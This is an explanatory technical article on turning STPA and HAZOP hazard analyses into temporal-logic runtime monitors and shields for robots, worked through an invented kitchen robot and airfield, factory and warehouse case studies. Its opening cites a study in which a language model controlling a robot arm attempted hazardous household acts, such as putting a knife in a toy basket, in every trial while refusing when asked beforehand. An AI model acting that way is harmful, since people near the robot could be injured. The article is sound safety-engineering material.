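# Translating hazard analysis into formal runtime safety constraints for robots

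## What hazard analyses and standards say, and what a runtime monitor needs

In a hazard analysis, safety engineers look for ways a machine could cause harm, usually before it goes into use. They write their results in ordinary language, such as "the robot must not hand over a hot drink when someone is too close". Runtime monitoring is a computer science technique in which a program observes a system while it works and compares its behaviour with a rule in exact, mathematical form. Translating a hazard analysis into runtime safety constraints means turning the engineers' sentences into such rules, so that a robot can check them continually as it moves and act before anyone gets hurt.

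Engineers developed much of the method for aircraft, trains, cars and industrial plant. It has a new use in household robots that choose their next step with a learned model, because no programmer wrote down what such a robot will do. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) put OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in control of a low-cost robot arm and gave it three household tasks with an obvious hazard, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. The model attempted the harmful act in all 15 trials and completed it in four. Grover then tested a check before the first motion, in which the same model was given the same camera frames and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. That check would have stopped all 15 hazardous instructions and none of 15 harmless ones. The samples are small, and a check before the first motion cannot account for a child who walks up to the arm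 half a minute later. For that, the robot needs a rule that stays in force while it moves, and a hazard analysis is a natural source for one.

### An invented kitchen

One example will recur from here on, and it is invented. A robot with wheels and a single arm helps in a family kitchen. It fetches, carries and stirs on spoken request, and a language model chooses its next step. Its hazard analysis contains these entries:

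- UCA-1: The robot moves a hot drink when a person is too close.
- UCA-2: The robot leaves the kitchen while the hob is on and unattended.
- UCA-3: The robot does not stop its arm when a person enters the arm's path.

"UCA" stands for unsafe control action, a term from the hazard analysis method STPA.

### The four steps of STPA

Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) presents System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) as a search for inadequate control, whether or not any component has failed. Many older methods start from component failures. The difference matters for a robot directed by a language model, because such a robot can scald someone even when all its motors and sensors work.

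The first step is to list losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the people concerned want to prevent, such as a burn. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case surroundings. In the handbook's example, engineers at a nuclear power plant can control the release of radioactive material but not the wind that carries it towards a town, so the release is the hazard. For the kitchen, the losses might be L-1, injury to a person, and L-2, damage to the home. The hazards might be H-1, hot liquid moving close enough to a person to scald them; H-2, a hob left on unattended; and H-3, an arm moving on a course to strike someone. Analysts should keep the word "unsafe" out of a hazard because it makes the definition circular. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, which is a requirement in ordinary language that the system must meet. For example, "aircraft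 violate minimum separation standards" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation standards".

In step two, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands what. Each controller sends control actions to the process below it and receives feedback from it. In the kitchen, the language model commands a motion controller, which commands the wheels and the arm, and cameras and joint sensors send readings back. The diagram alone can reveal missing feedback. For example, a robot responsible for never abandoning a lit hob needs to know whether the hob is lit, but it can't get that information from an old hob with no data connection and knobs outside the camera's view.

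Each controller also has a process model, its internal picture of the things it controls and their surroundings. A process model variable is one item in that picture, with a list of the values it can take. Thomas's *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis* gives the example of a train door controller, where the variable "train motion" can be stopped, moving or unknown, and "door obstruction" can be person in doorway, person not in doorway or unknown. The value "unknown" is needed because a controller often has to act without a reading. *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA* (Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and Leveson, 2015) sorts the variables by whether they describe the controller's own internal state, the data and commands it receives through its interfaces, or the state of other components around it.

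Step three produces the unsafe control actions. A UCA is a control action that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment, and the context is the combination of conditions that makes it unsafe. A well-formed entry has five parts, which for UCA-1 are the source (the robot), the type (provides), the control action (a command to move a hot drink), the context (when a person is too close) and a link to the hazard (H-1). The analyst takes every control action in the diagram and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe:

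- The controller does not give the command, and its absence leads to a hazard. UCA-3 is of this type.
- The controller gives the command, and that leads to a hazard, as in UCA-1 and UCA-2.
- The command would be safe but comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The robot might open its gripper before the person has hold of the cup.
- A continuous command stops too soon or lasts too long, as when the robot goes on pouring after the cup is full.

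The handbook describes these categories as provably complete. In *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024) count six, separating too early from too late and stopped too soon from applied too long, because each leads to a different formula. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) also applies essentially the same four categories to advanced AI systems.

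Analysts can write the context informally, as in the kitchen entries, or fill in a context table with one column for each process model variable. Thomas's table for the command "open the train doors" comes down to five rows:

| Train motion | Emergency | Train position | Is the command hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | Any | Yes |
| Moving | Yes | Any | Yes |
| Stopped | Yes | Any | No |
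| Stopped | No | Not at platform | Yes |
| Stopped | No | At platform | No |

A computer could almost check a table like this as written, because every cell holds one value from a short list. The same table for UCA-1 would need a column for the person's distance, with the values "too close" and "far enough", and most of the difficulty would be in deciding which value applies.

Inverting a UCA gives a constraint on one controller, such as "the robot must not move a hot drink when a person is too close." STPA is a worst-case method, so analysts keep a UCA on the list even where a safeguard already exists. The person writing monitors will therefore receive a list that includes hazards a lid or a thermal cut-out already controls.

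Step four identifies loss scenarios, which describe either why a controller would issue an unsafe control action or why a correct command would fail to have its effect. In one handbook scenario for an aircraft's automatic brakes, the wheel speed signal momentarily drops to zero during anti-skid operation. The controller's process model then has the value "stopped", so the controller does not brake although the aircraft is still rolling. Such scenarios matter for monitors because a monitor that reads the same faulty signal as the controller will miss the same violation. This step has been the least systematic of the four. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, quotes the complaint that it "feels ad-hoc" and reports on a formal procedure that is more repeatable and often catches flaws nobody had noticed, but has more steps and rules and takes longer to teach.

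### Hazard logs, HAZOP tables and standards

Whether or not a project uses STPA, the results of its hazard analysis usually end up in a hazard log, a maintained record of each hazard, its severity, its causes and the measures against it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) suggests recording a reference number for each hazard, a short description, the severity of the related accident, probability targets, a decision on whether the risk needs further reduction, the action taken or the reason for taking none, and a pointer to the full analysis. The log can link one hazard to several accidents and one accident to several hazards. Its reports separate controls already in place from those still under consideration. Entries are never deleted. If a hazard no longer applies, the administrator closes its entry and records why.

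A row for the kitchen might hold "H-1, hot liquid close to a person; severity serious; lidded cup in place, distance rule planned; open". This is a good record for managing risk but a poor starting point for a programmer, because it includes no signal to read and no command to block. Some recent work on robots narrows this gap. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots with learned components, includes observable signals among the fields of a hazard record. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes SafeGate, in which a language model examines each command to the robot for four categories of hazard at each of three levels (task, environment and user). The resulting report records a mechanism and a severity for every hazard. For tasks that pass the safety checks, later stages produce "safety contracts" that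 a monitor can use.

HAZOP, the hazard and operability study, comes from the process industries. Analysts apply guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "early" or "late" to each element of a design and ask what would happen if the element deviated from its intended behaviour in that way. Each row of the resulting table lists the element, the guide word, the deviation, its possible causes and effects, a severity and a recommendation. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML*, applies the guide words to diagrams of how a person and a robot interact. In one row for an assistive robot, the deviation is a battery with too little charge and the effect is that the patient falls. This row gives the translator a quantity to monitor, the battery charge, but doesn't specify which command the robot should refuse when the charge is low. A UCA specifies the command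 but often leaves the quantities vague.

A log entry or a HAZOP row concerns one system and the people around it, while a clause in a standard applies to every product within the standard's scope and usually sets requirements for a company. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, has one part for manufacturers and another for the integrators who build robots into a workplace, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*. A clause also doesn't include the history of a particular hazard, so whoever translates it has to work out which of the robot's control actions it concerns, and in what context.

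A clause does not apply if the robot or its use is outside the standard's scope. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), which is part 1 of ISO 10218, excludes uses where the public has access, such as service robots and consumer products. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), which covers robots that share a workspace with people, also excludes non-industrial robots, though it states that its principles can be useful elsewhere. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has absorbed this guidance. The kitchen robot fits better under ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots. Even a standard that applies may not specify how to analyse hazards. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues observe that the car standard ISO 26262 and the American military standard MIL-STD-882 set out a general process but do not require a particular analysis technique, and Guiochet finds a similar lack of specific guidance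 in the standards for robots.

### Reading a formula aloud

A monitor needs a specification, which is the safety constraint rewritten as a formula or an automaton that a machine can check. The formula applies to a trace, the sequence of states and actions that the robot produces as it runs. The formula's smallest parts are predicates, statements about the current state that are true or false, such as "hob is on". Larger formulas combine or modify predicates with ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then").

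Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators that refer to the rest of the trace. Signal temporal logic (STL) puts time limits on these operators. In the table, p and q are any statements, and a and b are times counted from now.

| Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|
| G p | Always p: p holds now and in every later state. |
| F p | Eventually p: p holds now or in some later state. |
| X p | Next p: p holds in the next state. |
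| p U q | p until q: q holds at some point, and p holds up to that point. |
| G[a,b] p | p holds at every moment between a and b. |
| F[a,b] p | p holds at some moment between a and b. |
| p U[a,b] q | q holds at some moment between a and b, and p holds up to that moment. |

The readings of the timed operators follow *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026). Definitions of "until" differ slightly. Petzold and von Hanxleden also require p to hold in the state in which q becomes true. This one-step difference could matter if p is "the gripper is closed" and q is "the person has the cup".

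The formula G(spill → F wiped) combines operators and means that whenever there is a spill, someone or something eventually wipes it up. LTL does not measure elapsed time, so a robot that wipes the floor a month later still satisfies this formula. G(spill → F[0,60] wiped), with time in seconds, requires that the spill be wiped up within a minute.

STL also works with real-valued signals. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses predicates of the form v ≥ ε, where v is a signal, such as a distance in metres, and ε is a threshold. Because both are numbers, a formula can have a degree of satisfaction, called its robustness, as well as a verdict. The robustness of v ≥ ε is v − ε. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "always" takes the smallest value over its interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.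 Suppose a robot has to keep its speed at or below 0.5 metres per second for ten seconds. If its highest speed in that time is 0.4, it satisfies the formula with a robustness of 0.1. If its speed peaks at 0.7, even briefly, it violates the formula with a robustness of −0.2.

### Monitors and shields

A monitor checks the running robot against a specification and reports violations. *RTAMT* (2025) describes a monitoring library that computes the robustness of STL formulas while a robot operates. The library can also handle operators that refer to the past, such as "since". These suit monitoring better than "eventually" because their values depend only on readings the robot already has, not on future ones.

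A shield also blocks or replaces actions that would lead to a violation. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes post-shields from pre-shields. A post-shield checks each action the decision-maker chooses before it is carried out, and replaces it if it is unsafe. A pre-shield gives the decision-maker a list of safe actions to choose from. Designers compute both kinds from a specification and an abstract model of the surroundings, so the guarantee depends on how well the model fits those surroundings. They also need a fallback, such as braking, in case the system enters a state the shield should have prevented.

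For UCA-1, a monitor would raise an alarm when the robot moves the cup beside a child, and a shield would refuse the command to move. For UCA-3, the hazard is a missing command, so the shield may have nothing to refuse and has to issue the stop itself. Each power to intervene also reduces permissiveness, which is how much of its normal work the robot can still do. For example, a shield that never let the robot lift a cup would prevent every scald but make the robot useless to the family.

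### What the sentence lacks

*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a hot drink as its main example, with an imaginary robot carrying one past a person or a dog. Tsai and colleagues list six things that have to stay connected: the task, the intended safety requirement, the implemented representation of that requirement, the evidence from sensors and history, the action the robot selects or is free to take, and the physical outcome. Translation produces the implemented representation, and it can go wrong even when everything else goes right, for instance if the rule covers people but omits the dog. They also assume that the robot still has enough information, time and control to take a safe action, but the three kitchen sentences provide for none of these.

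A runtime monitor needs information in the form of observable predicates. UCA-1 contains at least three: the robot is holding a drink, the drink is hot, and a person is too close. Each needs a grounding, which is a rule or perception model that computes the predicate's value from sensor data. An ordinary camera can show a cup and a person, but it cannot directly measure the tea's temperature. "Unattended" in UCA-2 is even harder to ground, because a person may be in the room but asleep.

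Before a monitor can run, someone has to supply the numbers that the hazard analysis leaves out. "Too close", for example, has to become a distance or a formula that yields one. Analysts leave such values out because the handbook recommends starting STPA before the main design decisions, when nobody yet knows how fast the arm will move or how well it will brake. The handbook's own worked constraints contain phrases such as "within TBD seconds".

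UCA-3 also needs a time limit. If the rule required an immediate stop, the robot would violate it every time a person reached across the worktop, because no arm stops instantly. Without a deadline, a monitor could never report a violation, because the arm might still stop later. The limit also has to allow for the robot's delays in sensing, computing and braking, so a check usually has to trigger inside a safety margin, the zone before the limit in which action can still prevent the violation.

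The last thing missing is the intervention, the action that the monitor or shield takes. UCA-2 rules out leaving the kitchen but doesn't specify what the robot should do instead. It could refuse the errand, wait by the hob, call someone, or turn the hob off if it has the means, but a family halfway through cooking dinner might object to any of these. Stopping is not always safe. An arm that freezes while pouring from a kettle will keep pouring. If a new task arrives while the robot still holds a hot drink, Tsai and colleagues have it secure the load first.

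## Deciding which hazard entries a runtime monitor can handle

A hazard analysis can produce dozens of entries, and some will never work as runtime rules, however well someone writes the formula. A monitor can handle an entry only if it can observe the unsafe condition, has an intervention that prevents the harm, and has time to use it. Engineers should check this before writing any formula, because an entry that fails any of these conditions needs a different safeguard or different wording.

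*Définition de règles de sécurité-innocuité vérifiables en ligne pour des systèmes autonomes* (Mekki-Mokhtar, Blanquart and colleagues, 2011) presents this test as a flowchart and applies it to a robot that helps elderly patients walk. The engineer starts from a condition sufficient to avoid a dangerous situation and checks whether the robot can observe the variables in it. If it can't, the engineer considers adding sensors. Next, the engineer checks whether the variables' values leave room for a safety margin. If they don't, a time margin may work instead, provided the robot can violate the condition briefly without harm. For example, a robot that has to stay in contact with a nurse's control panel can probably tolerate half a second without a signal. Finally, the engineer checks that the robot can carry out a suitable action.

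When a runtime monitor cannot handle a condition, engineers use another mechanism, such as an interlock, or reconsider the robot's specification, design or intended use. Mekki-Mokhtar and colleagues obtained more than thirty rules for the walking aid by this selection process but do not report how many conditions a monitor could not handle.

### An airfield robot and a factory robot

*Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019), a doctoral thesis from the LAAS laboratory in Toulouse, gives counts for every stage of such a selection. The robot in the thesis, from the French company Sterela, measures the brightness of airport runway lights at night. A light sensor on its side arm passes 15 to 20 centimetres above the lamps at up to 1.4 metres per second. An operator supervises with a tablet from the end of the runway but cannot see the robot.

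The analysts used Guiochet's HAZOP-UML method to derive 1,623 possible deviations from the 47 messages and 24 conditions in their diagrams of the robot's work. Only 226 of the deviations were meaningful for this robot, and 97 had a severity above zero. Because several deviations can describe the same danger, the 97 represented ten hazards.

The monitor covers four of the ten hazards: dangerous speed, being unable to free the runway, entering an unauthorised zone, and hitting an obstacle. Operating rules cover five: a runway open to planes, a low battery, wrongly checked lights, an unavailable operator, and a fall while people load or unload the robot. The mechanical structure addresses the last hazard, debris on the runway.

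Similar mistakes can have different safeguards. If the operator loads the wrong map, the robot may drive into a prohibited zone. The robot can measure its distance to the zone and stop, so a monitor can handle this hazard. If the robot drives to the wrong runway, it may meet a landing plane. Its lasers cannot detect which runways the control tower has opened, and stopping in front of an aircraft would not help. For this hazard, the analysts relied on the tower to validate the mission and on the operator to check that the robot is on the right runway.

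The collision hazard passed the test only after the robot was given a third laser scanner, mounted on its side arm. The two original lasers could not distinguish a lamp, which the arm has to pass over, from a person, whom it must never approach. A monitor with only these lasers would have had to keep the arm away from everything, including the lamps. The monitor has enough time to stop the robot partly because an operating rule keeps vehicles off the runway during the mission. The stopping distance therefore only has to allow for pedestrians walking at about 5 kilometres per hour. If someone drives a vehicle onto the runway anyway, the robot may stop too late.

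The same laboratory had earlier studied a KUKA factory robot, a wheeled platform with an arm that carries boxes of parts among human workers. *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)* (Masson, Machin and colleagues, 2016) reports that the robot's hazard analysis produced 100 rows with non-zero severity and 13 safety invariants. A safety invariant is a condition on observable variables that must always hold, such as the arm not extending beyond the platform while the platform moves. According to Masson's thesis, the monitor could handle seven of the 13. The figures for deviations and hazards in the KUKA column come from Guiochet.

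| | Sterela | KUKA |
|---|---|---|
| Deviations examined | 1,623 | 2,520 |
| Deviations interpreted | 226 | 152 |
| Rows with non-zero severity | 97 | 100 |
| Hazards | 10 | 28 |
| Suitable for the monitor | 4 of 10 hazards | 7 of 13 invariants |

In both cases the monitor could handle roughly half, but the figures are only loosely comparable because one counts hazards and the other counts invariants. Both figures come from the same laboratory and the same method. HAZOP-UML concentrates on hazards that arise during operation, so electric shocks and sharp edges are not counted. The monitor's share of a complete hazard log would probably be smaller.

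Severity is a poor guide to which entries a monitor can handle. In one KUKA row, the robot holds out its gripper after the user has stopped paying attention, and the gripper hits the user. The analysts rated this "serious" but derived no invariant. In another, the robot tilts an open box and parts fall on someone. They rated this "moderate", but a tilt angle is easy to measure, and the row has an invariant.

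Even the tilted box was difficult to handle, because the monitor lacked a suitable intervention. It could stop the arm from rotating but could not control the gripper, so it could not prevent the robot from picking up a box with the gripper already tilted. The team weakened the rule so that it applied only outside the storage area. KUKA considered parts falling inside that area not very dangerous, because they would fall from a low height. In another version of the design, the monitor could also lock the gripper, which let it enforce the original rule everywhere. The weaker rule avoided the cost of a new intervention, which requires adding actuators or making existing ones reliable, but it permits some of the falls that the analysts wanted to prevent.

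### Restating a hazard through its causes

When a monitor cannot observe or prevent a hazard directly, an analyst can identify its causes and write constraints on the ones the monitor can handle. Masson's clearest example is the Sterela hazard "impossibility to free the runway". Air traffic controllers may need to reopen a runway quickly for an emergency landing, and a robot standing on it would be in the way.

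The original plan was for the robot to drive itself off. Relying on this would have required Sterela to certify everything involved, including the navigation system, sensors, motors and battery. The robot could not measure its battery charge precisely, so it might have run out of power halfway to the edge. A rough measurement is sometimes enough. For the walking-aid robot, Guiochet's analysts recommended using the lowest plausible estimate of the charge before helping a patient to stand. If that estimate is too low, the robot refuses to start and the patient is confused but unhurt, whereas an evacuating robot could cause harm by either underestimating or overestimating its charge.

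The analysts therefore proposed that the operator should fetch the robot, which requires knowing where it is in the dark. The robot regularly transmits its location, and the analysts assumed that the positioning and the radio link were reliable enough for every transmitted location to be correct, so the operator could lose track of the robot only if the link broke. They turned the hazard into the constraint "the robot must not move if the communication is not operational". The monitor needs only the time since the link failed and whether the robot is moving, and it intervenes by bringing the robot to a full stop. Because the robot stops as soon as the link fails, the last location it sent remains roughly correct.

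This constraint ensures that the operator can find the robot, but it does not keep the runway clear. The monitor's intervention can even leave the robot standing on the runway. The robot would also satisfy the constraint if it broke down in front of an approaching aircraft with its radio still working. Clearing the runway then depends on whether the operator is available and can reach and remove the robot in time. The monitor checks neither, and "operator unavailable" is a separate hazard on the same list, covered by an operating rule. The monitor would also not detect a wrong location, because the analysts assumed that this would not happen.

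Other analysts might have chosen a different constraint. An earlier list on LAAS's project page, *The 4mob Robot, a Case Study from Sterela*, says the robot "must not travel a long distance" when communication is broken. This rule tolerates brief interruptions, but the operator may have to search a longer stretch of runway. The page also includes "the robot must not fall", which is not among the thesis's four invariants.

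Masson writes in the thesis that "no method has yet been defined" for analysing a hazard's causes and turning them into invariants, so people must do it by hand, using their expertise. Masson adds that some causes may not translate at all. HAZOP-UML offers some protection because the analysts also list their assumptions, which experts in the field must then confirm. The assumption that an operator can reach the robot before a plane lands seems an obvious one to include.

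### Where the other entries go

A hazard entry that a monitor cannot handle still needs a safeguard. A design change is often the most dependable one because it can work without sensors, as a lid on a cup does. Instructions and operating rules depend on people following them, which is reasonable to expect at an airport with a control tower and trained operators, but much less so in a family kitchen.

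For robots with learned components, some entries should be handled during training and evaluation. Negri (2026), in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, presents a framework for warehouse robots that Amazon Robotics is still developing. An STPA led to eight safety requirements, and Negri assigns six of them to a new runtime supervisor. Under one of the six, if the robot's sensor data differ too much from its training data, the supervisor has two seconds to issue a command to slow to 0.5 metres per second. The existing motion controller, which has dedicated real-time hardware, remains responsible for issuing a stop command within 100 milliseconds of detecting a person inside the braking distance. At its top speed of 2 metres per second, the robot travels 20 centimetres in 100 milliseconds but 4 metres in two seconds, so the supervisor's slowdown could not replace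 the stop command.

The remaining requirement is that the perception model detect at least 98% of hazards across 50,000 test scenarios, which Negri leaves to training. One cause in the analysis is that the model was not trained on workers in yellow vests. A monitor that relies on the same model could miss these workers too. The figures in Negri's slides are targets, and the pilot with ten robots had not yet taken place.

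*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed procedure for sending hazards back into training. It applies to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards through trial and error. Such a network converts sensor readings directly into movements, so analysts cannot easily pick out individual control actions as they would in ordinary STPA. Instead, they divide the mission into phases, test the trained controller in each phase under disturbances such as wind or sensor noise, and use the failures to identify unsafe control actions and their causes.

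They tried this on a simulated delivery drone in a forest. When the drone had to fly around a tree, it succeeded every time in still air, 95% of the time in wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 metres per second and 40% at 18. The main problem in the wind was that the drone steered too weakly or too strongly. In response, the researchers added training stages with increasing wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They also derived operating limits. Until the controller improves, the drone should fly only in wind of up to 4.5 metres per second and around obstacles like those in its training.

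A monitor can sometimes handle a rejected entry by checking one of these limits instead. It would be hard for a monitor to check whether a neural network is steering hard enough around a tree, but it can easily read the wind speed and block the launch if the wind is too strong.

The evidence for the rest of the procedure is limited. Senczyszyn and colleagues do not report how the drone performed after retraining, so their experiment shows that the analysis can find weaknesses but not that retraining removes them. Their wind limit also seems generous, since the drone already failed 5% of the time at 4.5 metres per second. Even with a single tree and no wind, it sometimes came closer than the required 25 centimetres. They acknowledge that the method may miss rare cases and that a real flight could reveal failures that the simulation did not.

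### Sorting the kitchen entries

UCA-1, moving a hot drink when a person is too close, suits a monitor if the robot can decide which drinks are hot. It could use an infrared thermometer, or it could treat every cup as hot, but then it would not carry cold water past a child either. The monitor would block the movement or stop it gently. There is usually time to do this because the robot can start slowing down while the person is still some distance away. However, a child who runs into a stationary robot can still be scalded without the constraint being violated, so the family also needs the lidded cup.

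UCA-2, leaving the kitchen while the hob is on and unattended, easily meets the time and intervention criteria. The robot can run the check before it sets off, and it can always decline to leave. The entry fails on observation because the robot cannot read the old hob and has no reliable way to tell whether anyone is attending to it. The entry could be restated to say that the robot must not leave during a cooking task it has taken on until a person confirms that they have taken over. The robot can check this against its own task record and the person's reply. The restatement doesn't cover a hob that a parent lit before going to answer the door. Either a hob that switches itself off or a hob sensor combined with a workable definition of "unattended" would cover that case.

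Whether a monitor can handle UCA-3, failing to stop the arm when a person enters its path, depends mostly on how quickly the robot can react. A depth camera can detect the person unless something blocks its view, such as an open cupboard door or the arm itself, and the monitor can then issue the stop command. But if the arm moves at 1 metre per second and the robot needs 0.3 seconds to detect the person and brake, the arm can travel up to 30 centimetres before it stops, while the person's hand is moving too. A check that waits for a language model's reply will usually be too slow. A monitor can therefore handle this entry only if the arm moves slowly or the check runs on fast, dedicated hardware, as in Negri's warehouse robots. Soft padding and force-limited motors would reduce the harm when the arm cannot stop in time.

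## Writing unsafe control actions as temporal-logic formulas

An unsafe control action (UCA) that a monitor can handle is still written as a sentence. To turn it into a formula, an engineer first works out exactly which situations belong to its context, then chooses temporal operators that fit the way the command is unsafe. Tables make defining the context fairly routine. Choosing the operators is harder, and the two research groups whose rules appear below disagree about what several UCA types mean.

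### From a sentence to a table

Thomas leaves out the link to the hazard and writes the other four parts of a UCA as a list. The type is either "provided" or "not provided". For example, an operator opening the doors of a moving train becomes (operator, provided, open doors, train motion = moving). In logic, a context with several variables is a conjunction, because it holds only when every variable has its listed value.

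Context tables come from Thomas's doctoral thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2013). A program can generate the rows, and engineers can state their judgements about them as rules. In Thomas's table for a steam valve in a nuclear plant, four variables with two values each give 16 rows, and a tool can fill in the last column from three rules. One rule is that keeping the valve open is harmless if nothing has ruptured.

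Tables grow quickly as variables and values are added. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016), in *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach*, analysed the cruise control of a small Lego robot that follows another one. Three variables with five values each gave 125 rows for every command. They kept 25, using a software-testing method that includes every pair of values from different variables in at least one row. They found 32 unsafe scenarios, but a hazard that depends on a particular combination of all three values could be among the 100 rows they dropped.

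The table for UCA-1, moving a hot drink when a person is too close, is small enough to fill in completely. The command is "move", and each variable can also be unknown:

| Load | Nearest person | Is moving hazardous? |
|---|---|---|
| Hot drink | Too close | Yes |
| Hot drink | Unknown | Yes |
| Hot drink | Far enough | No |
| Unknown | Too close | Yes |
| Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Unknown | Far enough | No |
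| Anything else, or nothing | Any | No |

The original sentence covers only the first row. The other three hazardous rows are marked hazardous as a precaution, because the robot lacks a reading in each. Together, the four rows make the context hot ∧ near, where "hot" is true unless a reading shows that the load is not a hot drink, and "near" is true unless a reading shows that everyone is far enough away. The drawback is that a robot with a blocked camera will not carry tea across an empty kitchen.

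The table also doesn't distinguish between directions of movement. Backing away from a child is probably safer than standing beside them with a full cup, but the analysts would need to add a column for direction to allow it.

In Thomas's method an engineer judges the rows. *FSTPA-I* (2013), by Asare, Lach and Stankovic, moves that judgement to the start. The engineer lists the state variables, their possible values, the states that must never occur and any time limits. This list determines a diagram of the system's safe behaviour. The analyst then changes the diagram for one command at a time and checks whether the changed diagram reaches a forbidden state.

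The two basic alterations are "omission", in which the command never takes effect, and "commission", in which the controller can give the command in every safe state where it is possible. Asare and colleagues derive the timing types from these two. For a late command, for instance, they apply omission and then commission, because the command is missing when the system needs it and present when the system no longer needs it.

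Asare and colleagues tested the method on an earlier STPA of the HTV, a Japanese cargo spacecraft that astronauts catch with the robotic arm of the International Space Station. Before the catch, ground staff enable a mechanism that lets the craft break free in an emergency. The earlier analysts had written that enabling it too late would only delay the capture. Asare and colleagues point out that this depends on what the command is late for. If it comes after the crew have started to grapple the craft, the craft may be unable to separate in an emergency. "Too early" and "too late" therefore need a reference point, which can be another event or an amount of elapsed time.

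The HTV has 192 states with 14 possible transitions from each, so judging every situation by hand would take a long time. However, the accuracy of the automatic check depends on the list of forbidden states, which people still have to write.

### Two sets of rules for six types

In the formulas below, c means "the context holds" and a means "the robot sends the command". A trace lists steps in order, each marked c, a, ca (both) or – (neither). For example, in the trace "–, c, ca", the context starts to hold in the second step and still holds in the third, when the robot sends the command.

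The translation also requires the release operator, R. The formula q R p, read "q releases p", means that p holds up to and including the first step in which q is true. If q never becomes true, p must hold forever.

| UCA type | Abdulkhaleq and Wagner | Petzold and von Hanxleden |
|---|---|---|
| Provided | G(c → ¬a) | G(c → ¬a) |
| Not provided | G(c → X a) | (c → ((a R c) ∧ F a)) ∧ G((¬c ∧ X c) → X((a R c) ∧ F a)) |
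| Too late | G((c → a) ∧ ¬(c U a)) | (c → a) ∧ G(¬c → X(c → a)) |
| Too early | G((a → c) ∧ ¬(a U c)) | G((¬c ∧ X c) → ¬a) |
| Applied too long | No rule | G((c ∧ a) → X(¬c → ¬a)) |
| Stopped too soon | No rule | G((c ∧ a) → X(¬a → ¬c)) |

In a "provided" row, the context is the situation in which the command is dangerous, while in a "too early" row, it is the situation the command should have waited for.

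#### Provided

Both groups use the same formula for this type. UCA-1 becomes G((hot ∧ near) → ¬move), which the trace "–, c, –" satisfies and "–, ca" violates.

Whether the formula catches the hazard depends on what *a* means. Suppose the language model outputs a command to take the tea to the table while everyone is far away, and a child walks up five seconds later. If *a* means "the robot sends the command", the trace is "a, –, c, c", and the formula holds even though the robot carries the tea past the child. For this entry, *a* must mean "the robot is moving the drink". Asare and colleagues make a similar distinction between discrete commands, which take effect at once, and timed commands, which take time and may never finish.

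#### Not provided

In UCA-3, which is of this type, the robot does not stop its arm when a person enters the arm's path. Here c is "a person is in the path" and a is "the robot sends a stop command". Petzold and von Hanxleden observe that the type has two readings. Either the robot must send the command in every step while the context lasts, or it must send it at least once before the context ends. The trace "–, c, ca, c, –" is unsafe on the first reading and safe on the second.

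They attribute the every-step reading to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner and quote the older rule as G(c → a). Abdulkhaleq and Wagner printed G(c → X a), and the added "next" operator changes the verdicts. In the trace "–, ca, –", the robot sends the stop command as soon as someone enters the path, and the person is gone by the next step. This violates the printed rule because the robot did not send the command again once the path was clear.

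Petzold and von Hanxleden choose the once-only reading for their own rule. Its two halves impose the same requirement, one for a context that already holds in the first step and the other for a context that begins later. The subformula a R c means that the context cannot end before the robot has sent the command, and F a excludes a trace in which the context lasts forever and the command never comes.

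This rule is too weak for UCA-3. The trace "c, c, c, c, ca" satisfies it, although the arm may have hit the person by the fifth step. The trace "ca, c, c" also satisfies it, although the arm might start again while the person is still there. One stop command is enough if it locks the arm until someone releases it, but if the arm moves again as soon as the command lapses, the robot has to keep sending it.

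The 2024 paper does not follow the once-only reading consistently either. In its appendix, the tool-generated formulas for two "not provided" entries use the every-step reading. A year later, Petzold and von Hanxleden noted in *Safe Behavior Model Synthesis* that the UCA types have no official interpretation and that it remains to be seen whether STPA users will accept theirs. An engineer who uses any set of translation rules therefore has to check the reading with the analysts who wrote the entry.

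#### Too late

The older rule for this type is G((c → a) ∧ ¬(c U a)). Petzold and von Hanxleden show that some traces violate it even though the command is on time, such as "ca, ca" and so on without end. The fault is more general than their examples, and four steps are enough to show it:

1. The formula c U a is true in any step where a is true, because "until" has nothing left to wait for.
2. The rule requires ¬(c U a) in every step, so the robot can never send the command.
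3. The rule also requires c → a in every step, so whenever the context holds, the robot must send the command.
4. Both requirements can hold only if the context never arises.

With the slightly stricter "until" that Petzold and von Hanxleden use, the robot may send the command outside the context, but the context still can't arise without a violation. Anyone who reaches across the worktop therefore causes one, however quickly the arm stops.

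The older rule for "too early" is the same formula with c and a swapped, so by the same argument it can hold only if the robot never sends the command.

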